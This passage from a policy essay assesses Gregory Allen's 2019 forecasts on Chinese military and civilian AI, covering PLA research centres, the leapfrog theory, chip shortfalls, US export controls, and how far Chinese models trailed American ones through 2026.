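Judgment 5 looks like the easiest of the sixteen to check. Allen reports that the National Innovation Institute of Defense Technology set up two centres in Beijing in early 2018, one for AI under Dai Huadong and one for unmanned systems under Yan Ye. Each had more than 100 researchers. He describes the institute as a subsidiary of the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), a PLA university.

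That appears to be wrong. In her own June 2019 testimony to the U.S.-China commission, Kania places the institute under the Academy of Military Science, the PLA body that helped host the Xiangshan Forum. Dai was also a professor at NUDT, which may explain the confusion. In a heading, Allen credits the Ministry of National Defense with founding the centres, but the academy and the university both report to the Central Military Commission.

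The correction makes the centres more interesting because the academy develops the PLA's doctrine, so its AI researchers work in the same organisation as the people who write about how China should fight. The correction does not affect Allen's larger point that the PLA was building up its own AI research. Allen cites no source for his staff figures, though he had met leaders of Chinese military AI organisations. He describes the combined centres as one of the largest government AI research organisations in the world, but also notes that SenseTime had about 600 research staff and Google's DeepMind about 700 employees. The AI centre worked on robotics, drone swarms, wireless communications and cybersecurity, and Allen thought it probably also did classified work.

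### The leapfrog argument

Under judgment 6 Allen explains why some Chinese thought that the weaker military might come out ahead. His everyday example is the telephone. Countries with few landlines took up mobile phones quickly because they had little old equipment to replace. The military version has three steps:

1. The United States has put its money into aircraft carriers, stealth aircraft and precision munitions, and companies and politicians with a stake in them will defend their budgets against cheaper AI weapons.
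2. China has less to protect, because the PLA regards much of its equipment as obsolete and has to replace it anyway.
3. China will therefore adopt military AI sooner, and can threaten American forces without matching them ship for ship.

Allen's example is the cheap, long-range robotic submarine, which China hoped could threaten American carrier groups.

In 2019 Allen attributed the leapfrog theory to "China's government", which he said thought AI "will be easier" to implement in China. In 2023 he wrote that "some leaders" saw the opportunity and that AI "could be easier" to implement. He made similar changes further down. A think-tank scholar's explanation of what "China believes" about American spending became an explanation of what "he believes", and a general Chinese view of AI as the cheaper path became one that "Chinese thinkers" held "in some cases".

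The narrower wording fits Allen's evidence better. Besides the scholar, he relies on Zeng Yi and the AIDP, and the sentence he quotes from the AIDP links "leapfrog development" to national competitiveness in general. However, Xi has encouraged similar hopes. Kania quotes him urging China, as a latecomer, to overtake its predecessors by "turning sharply to surpass".

Allen became more willing to make the argument himself as he became more cautious about what Chinese leaders believed. In one heading of his testimony, he writes that China "has advantages in AI adoption". He warned that the Pentagon spent most of its research money on existing systems and favoured "exquisite" equipment over cheap, expendable machines. He drew a parallel with stealth aircraft, which the United States fielded even though a Soviet physicist had done some of the key theoretical work in 1962. In the next section,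 though, he writes that China's obstacles to military AI are much like America's, namely too little data, talent and money.

The first step of the theory has held up fairly well, although the Pentagon did try to change its habits. In August 2023 it announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. The Belfer Center's *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan* argues that the United States needs such weapons, including fully autonomous ones that can finish a mission when communications fail. At least some Americans, then, saw the danger that the Chinese scholar described. But press reports put deliveries by the August 2025 deadline in the hundreds, which suggests that his doubts about American procurement were reasonable.

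The second step has weakened. Chinese military spending tripled between 2007 and 2017 in yuan, unadjusted for inflation, and the PLA used much of its growing budget to buy the kinds of equipment that the theory treats as a burden. It commissioned its third aircraft carrier in November 2025 and now has a large fleet of stealth fighters. As in America, admirals, shipbuilders and manufacturers back these programmes. The programmes also count against Allen's 2019 claim that China saw AI as an easier path than building its own equivalents of American systems, since China has pursued both.

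The third step has the biggest problem, because military AI depends on older technology. It needs sensors to collect data, networks to carry it and people who have learned to use both. An army that has not finished the computer stage of modernisation cannot easily skip to the AI stage in the way that a country can skip landlines and adopt mobile phones.

Chinese specialists make much the same complaint. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), by Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reviews dozens of Chinese-language journal articles on AI and warfare. The specialists worried about poor military data, inadequate sensors and communications networks, weak testing and systems that commanders could not trust. The articles are public, and experts who want bigger budgets have a reason to dwell on shortcomings, but they were writing for Chinese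 colleagues, who would notice invented problems.

Data may be the hardest of these problems to fix. As Allen said in 2023, a model learns to recognise what is in its training data, and a country at peace has few close-range images of its enemy's tanks. China's huge collection of face images from domestic surveillance is of little use for missile targeting. But surveillance has given Chinese officials experience of running AI on a large scale, and it has given companies such as SenseTime practice in working with the security services. The PLA also lacks recent combat experience, which Kania thought might lead it to expect too much of new technology.

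Despite this, the PLA has kept buying AI equipment. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), a CSET study by Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, examined 343 AI-related equipment contracts from public PLA procurement records of 2020 and estimated that the PLA was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. Intelligent and autonomous vehicles were the largest group of purchases, and most suppliers were private technology companies rather than state-owned arms makers. A later CSET study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), drew on more than 2,800 AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024. It found that state-owned arms companies and their institutes still led, but newer private firms and universities also won contracts.

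Contracts are better evidence than speeches because somebody has agreed to pay. But contract data leave out secret purchases, sellers can label ordinary software "intelligent" to help sell it, and a delivered system may sit unused. The contract counts in the two studies cannot be compared to calculate a growth rate, because the studies cover different periods and used different methods.

The purchases support Allen's claim under judgment 4 that China was pursuing military AI aggressively. They give much weaker support to the leapfrog theory, which depends on China adopting AI faster than the United States and gaining an advantage from having started behind. The Pentagon's 2022 report on China, which Allen quotes in his testimony, mostly describes ambitions, with the PLA "exploring" swarm warfare and "pursuing" greater autonomy for its drones. The NORINCO exercise shows that some of this has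 since reached the troops, but outsiders cannot judge from an exercise built around a new product how many ordinary units have the system or how well it would work under jamming.

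## Competition with the United States: two giants, four weaknesses and the chip forecast

Chinese specialists were more confident about civilian AI than PLA writers were about military AI. At the World Peace Forum in July 2018, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University presented the university's survey of the industry, which is the source of the phrase "two giants". Tsinghua ranked China first in the world in AI papers, highly cited papers, patents and venture capital, and second in AI companies and the size of its talent pool. Allen concluded in the CNAS report that China's leaders thought they had reached the AIDP's 2020 goal two years early.

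In the same survey, Tsinghua counted 18,232 AI specialists in China and 28,536 in the United States at the end of 2017. It classed 977 of those in China as top talent, about 5 percent, compared with 5,518 in the United States, about 19 percent. Tsinghua identified top talent by h-index, a score that rises as a researcher accumulates well-cited papers. This favours people with long careers, so the count probably understated how good China's younger researchers were.

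Kai-Fu Lee, a prominent Chinese venture capitalist, thought the shortage hardly mattered. He believed the big discoveries had been made and that applying them took large numbers of competent engineers. Some researchers at leading Western institutions agreed, telling Allen that others quickly replicate any breakthrough. But many of the people Allen met in China expected the shortage to hold the country back.

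Jeffrey Ding, an Oxford researcher whose translations Allen used, told the U.S.-China commission in June 2019 that national totals are a poor guide to AI capability. He looked separately at research quality, at chips and basic software as opposed to applications, and at individual branches of AI, and concluded that China was not poised to overtake the United States. Allen's data mostly support Ding, since China did best on Tsinghua's measures of volume.

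China's strengths also relied on foreigners. More than half of its AI papers had co-authors abroad. DJI, a Shenzhen company, had 74 percent of the world market for consumer drones, but it wrote all its flight software in Palo Alto. American parts, mostly chips, made up about 35 percent of its component costs. The ZTE affair had shown how dangerous such dependence could be.

### What China lacked

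Besides top talent, the people Allen met most often mentioned technical standards, software frameworks and semiconductors.

Standards matter because a company that owns a patent essential to a standard can charge everyone who uses that standard. Qualcomm, for instance, owned patents that every phone on a CDMA network needed. Huawei, ZTE and a Chinese state academy had since obtained hundreds of such patents for 5G, and China wanted to repeat this in AI, where standards were still immature.

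Programmers build AI systems with ready-made code called frameworks, such as Google's TensorFlow and Facebook's PyTorch. None of the popular ones was Chinese.

China's chip problem was more in manufacturing than in design. Huawei had designed one of the world's only two 7-nanometre (nm) phone processors, but TSMC made it in Taiwan. The nanometre figure identifies a generation of chip manufacturing, and a smaller number means a newer one. China's own best factories were only introducing 14 nm in 2019, five years after Intel and Samsung.

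### The case for old factories

Allen nevertheless thought China had better prospects in AI chips than in chips as a whole. He argued that health records do not help to train a driverless car, and that for some tasks a computer can generate its own training data by simulation or by playing against itself. In those cases a large collection of data is worth less, and computing power limits progress. Most AI developers got their computing power from graphics processing units (GPUs), which Nvidia designed and TSMC made.

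Chips designed only for AI seemed to offer a way around Nvidia. Google's first such chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), used a 28 nm process that was already widely available in China. Google said the TPU ran AI tasks 15 to 30 times faster than GPUs of the time. Chinese factories might therefore make excellent AI chips with old equipment.

The TPU does not prove that an old process can beat a new one, because the GPU in Google's comparison was also a 28 nm chip. Google had shown only that a specialised design beats a general one on the same process. Nvidia had also started building specialised AI circuits into its GPUs in 2017, and its later chips had both the better design and the newer process.

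The first TPU could only run trained models, not train new ones, and its memory was slow. Slow memory became a serious handicap with large language models. To write each fragment of text for a single user, a chip running a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, has to read 70 gigabytes from memory. If the first TPU could have held such a model, this would have taken about two seconds at its 34 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, reads about 3,350 gigabytes per second and needs about a fiftieth of a second. It uses stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which China also struggles to make.

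Software was another barrier. Allen explained in his 2023 testimony that programmers write AI software for Nvidia's CUDA platform, and a customer who leaves it has to solve many hard problems that CUDA has already solved. A Chinese chip with specifications that match Nvidia's can therefore still be much harder to use.

The argument held up better for small models in cars, cameras and appliances. Horizon Robotics, one of the start-ups Allen named, became a major supplier of driver-assistance chips to Chinese carmakers without using the newest manufacturing process, though TSMC makes the chips. The shift to large models was hard to foresee in detail, as OpenAI announced its GPT-2 language model eight days after the CNAS report came out. But Allen cited OpenAI's finding that the computing used in the largest training runs was doubling every few months, which made it likely that developers of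 such models would want the newest chips.

### Two dated forecasts

Allen cited a forecast from China's semiconductor industry association that Chinese producers would meet 49 percent of domestic demand by the end of 2019, up from 29 percent in 2014. The market researcher IC Insights later estimated that chips made in China made up 15.7 percent of the Chinese market by value in 2019, barely more than in 2014. Chinese-owned companies accounted for only 6.1 percent, because foreign firms such as Samsung ran many of the factories. The figures differ partly because the association adds together the revenues of designers, factories and packaging firms, which can count the same chip more than once. Still, the forecast greatly overstated China's self-sufficiency.

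Allen himself predicted that in the five years to February 2024, China would gain a lasting edge in many markets for AI applications and at least come closer to its rivals in many segments of the chip market. He allowed that a severe economic crisis in China or a "major change in U.S. policy to increase competitiveness" could upset this forecast.

The half of the prediction about applications came partly true. In early 2024 Chinese companies led the world in consumer drones and surveillance cameras, though they already did when Allen wrote. TikTok's recommendation software had also attracted a huge audience abroad. But the United States blacklisted SenseTime, Allen's favourite example, in October 2019, and the company was losing billions of yuan a year. American companies were clearly ahead in chatbots, the most important new market of the period.

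China narrowed the gap in some kinds of chips, but not in the most advanced manufacturing. By 2022, China's YMTC was making flash memory as advanced as its foreign rivals'. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, was two generations behind TSMC in 2019, at 14 nm against 7 nm, and still two behind in early 2024, at 7 nm against 3 nm. Allen had noted that European companies had signed deals to export 7 nm equipment to China, but the Dutch government, under American pressure, never allowed the most important machine to be exported there. China has therefore come closer to foreign leaders in some ordinary chips than in AI chips, although Allen was more optimistic about AI chips.

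His proviso does not excuse his failed predictions. Congress did pass a law to increase competitiveness, the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, but the factories it subsidised had produced little by early 2024. American export controls affected China's chipmakers much more. Allen left them out of his proviso, although he had just described how restrictions nearly destroyed ZTE. Three months after the CNAS report came out, Washington blacklisted Huawei, and in 2020 it stopped TSMC from making chips for the company, which was Allen's best example of Chinese chip design.

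### The October 2022 controls

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department went much further. Nvidia and its American rival AMD then had 95 percent of China's GPU market. Allen explained in his testimony how the new rules were meant to work:

- China could not buy the most powerful AI chips.
- It could not easily design its own, because the rules restricted American design software.
- It could not make them, because the rules restricted American chipmaking equipment.
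- It could not build replacement equipment, because the rules restricted American components.
- Washington would press its allies not to fill the gap.

Critics had warned against such rules before they appeared. In September 2022, ChinaFile's *New Export Controls on Chinese Semiconductors May Prove Self-Defeating* argued that broad limits on older equipment would hurt American firms and might do little damage to Chinese innovation.

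The best evidence that the controls slowed China comes from Chinese companies. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money. Moonshot, the maker of the Kimi models, usually leaves six months between major releases. It expects that gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all access to computing abroad, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Companies that want the rules relaxed have a reason to complain, but these complaints are embarrassing for a Chinese firm to make.

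The controls also had large gaps, so the early results are weak evidence of what strict controls would have done. DeepSeek trained the model that made it famous on Nvidia H800s, which Nvidia had designed to stay just within the 2022 limits and which Washington banned a year later. Chinese companies could also use foreign data centres to rent chips that they could not import. The Commerce Department did not issue a rule against this until November 2026 (Kurland, 2026, *New Export Controls on Remote Access*). On 3 December senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about how many advanced chips had been diverted to China, but the number was still uncertain after the hearing (McGuire, 2026, *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*).

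There is also evidence for the opposite effect. In 2023 Huawei sold a phone with a 7 nm processor made by SMIC, and in 2024 the government set up a third national chip fund of 344 billion yuan, compared with 138.7 billion for the first. Hale (2026), in *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'*, reports on research that found Chinese companies benefited from the restrictions. This is plausible, because Chinese AI firms that would usually buy Nvidia's chips must instead give local chipmakers the orders and practice they need. Huang said in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of China's market for advanced chips had fallen from 95 percent to zero.

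But the controls did not cause all of China's effort to build its own chip industry, since Made in China 2025 and the first chip fund came years earlier. The controls can also slow China's AI developers, who lose good chips now, while helping its chipmakers, who gain customers that may make them competitive later. Whether the controls benefit the United States depends on how valuable the intervening years of slower Chinese AI development are.

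### From competitiveness to enforcement

Four years after advising Washington to put its own competitiveness first, Allen told the U.S.-China commission that the government also had tools for influencing China's progress in AI. He said debate focused too much on which technologies to restrict and too little on enforcing the restrictions. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls for the Commerce Department, relied mainly on Google searches and Excel spreadsheets. Former officials told his team that the Russian or Chinese military could set up a shell company in days, while investigators might need years to expose it.

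Allen asked for $44.6 million more a year, including $25 million for better data analysis. Most of the rest would pay for 48 enforcement staff. He thought modern tools could make analysts five to ten times as productive.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. In 2019 restrictions risked pushing China towards self-reliance. By 2023 the United States had already provoked China with its strictest rules, so weak enforcement would bring the drawbacks of restrictions without the benefits. Even so, Allen had underestimated what American restrictions could do.

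Allen still held the later view in March 2025, when he argued in the CSIS paper *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* that DeepSeek's success did not show that the controls had failed. He also reported, citing government sources, the kind of evasion he had warned about: Huawei had used shell companies to get TSMC to make more than two million components for its AI chips.

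Others have since returned to something like his 2019 advice. Wessner (2026) argues in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership, and wants narrower restrictions and sustained investment in American innovation. The Trump administration has been inconsistent. It agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell China its fairly powerful H200 chip, then tightened the rules on remote access a year later. In *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), Rhodium Group describes a choice between making deals with China and enforcing the controls strictly, and expects something in between.

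### How far behind is China now?

Epoch AI, a research institute, finds that every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, and by seven on average.

Stanford's AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent, as Caixin Global (2026) reported in April. That month the US government's testing centre judged DeepSeek's newest model to be about eight months behind (CAISI, 2026). These estimates can both be true, because when the best models all score near the top of a test, a model eight months behind may score only a few points lower.

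The gap then appeared to close. Bloomberg Intelligence measured it at 6 percent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). Gordon (2026) reported that Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and said that it performed "competitively" with Anthropic's Fable 5, then the most advanced widely available model. Axios headlined its article *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), a stronger claim than Moonshot had made.

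British and American government testers soon found a large gap in at least one field, cybersecurity. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. In a test of writing attack code, the American models took full control of the target in about 20 of 41 cases, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

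In October, the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its index around harder tasks, giving 60 percent of the weight to tests whose questions or answers are secret. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had trailed the leader by 3 points on the old index. It trailed by 12 on the new one, scoring 46 to Claude Opus 5.5's 58. The gap grew because the index changed, not because the models did. The new figure is probably the better guide, since developers cannot easily tune a model to secret questions. Kimi K3.1 Pro still ranked first on one of the nine component tests.

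The gap has since grown because American companies released better models. In *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, the Chinese AI entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng (2026) reports that by early December Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, while the best Kimi model scored 47 and ranked twelfth.

Qi blames this partly on the loss of a shortcut called distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the output of a stronger one. Anthropic said in February 2026 that teams linked to DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 accounts. The companies have not confirmed all the details. But AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reported that a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents found increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' output. American companies are now trying to stop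 the practice.

This is a new version of the dependence that Allen described in 2019. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate the capabilities China builds with its own chips, talent and data from those it gets from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips and spying. A small gap between Chinese and American models is weak evidence of how China would do without American help.

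### The four weaknesses today

Semiconductors are still the worst of China's four weaknesses. An American official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that the company planned to make about 600,000 of its leading model in 2026. Nvidia said in October 2025 that it had shipped six million Blackwell processors in about a year, counting two per package. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype of the lithography machine that the Dutch would not sell them, but it had not yet made a working chip.

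Talent has improved the most since 2018, when people told Allen that China lacked its own top talent. MacroPolo, an American think tank, tracks researchers who publish at a leading AI conference. Between 2019 and 2022, the share of its top fifth working in China rose from 11 to 28 percent, while the share working in the United States fell from 59 to 42 percent. A 2025 study from Stanford's Hoover Institution found that more than half of DeepSeek's researchers had never studied or worked outside China.

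China's software frameworks never displaced PyTorch, and CUDA is still the standard platform for AI chips. But Chinese companies have gained influence over other developers by publishing the weights of many of their models, which anybody can then download and adapt. Allen's contacts had hoped to get this influence from frameworks, and the CNAS report did not foresee that it would come from open models. In the year to August 2025, Chinese models overtook American ones in downloads of new open models, according to a study by MIT and the company Hugging Face. In October 2026 the two best models with published weights on Artificial Analysis' index were both Chinese, although their score of 32 was far below the leaders'.

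China's weakness in standards has changed less. China planned to write more than 50 national and industry standards for AI by 2026, but few people abroad have to follow its national standards. The most widely used convention for connecting AI models to other software, the Model Context Protocol, came from Anthropic, a US company.

### Is it one race?

Some observers think that comparing the best models misses what China is trying to do. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan, issued in August 2025, aims for AI agents and devices to reach 70 percent penetration across the economy by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. This focus on use is close to Kai-Fu Lee's view that applying AI matters more than inventing it. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) quotes Chinese analysts who concede that tighter controls could limit access to advanced computing, but say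 that demand for cheap AI services could speed the move to Chinese chips. Gul (2026) adds in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that the United States has three leading developers while China has a changing group of dozens, so the failure of any one Chinese developer matters less.

The argument is right about what Chinese ministries measure, but Chinese companies still aim for the frontier. Moonshot compared Kimi K3 with the best American model on the day of its release, and the AIDP's goal of leading the world by 2030 still stands. A country short of advanced chips would also concentrate on cheap, useful AI in any case.

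How much this matters depends on whether a lead in AI helps the leader pull further ahead. If it does not, a hospital or factory loses little by using a seven-month-old model. Qi worries that it does, because American companies now use their best models to develop better ones. The evaluation group METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, probably mainly for this reason. Qi does not think a lasting American advantage has been proved, and expects China to do better in video, robotics and other fields where its factories and apps supply the data.
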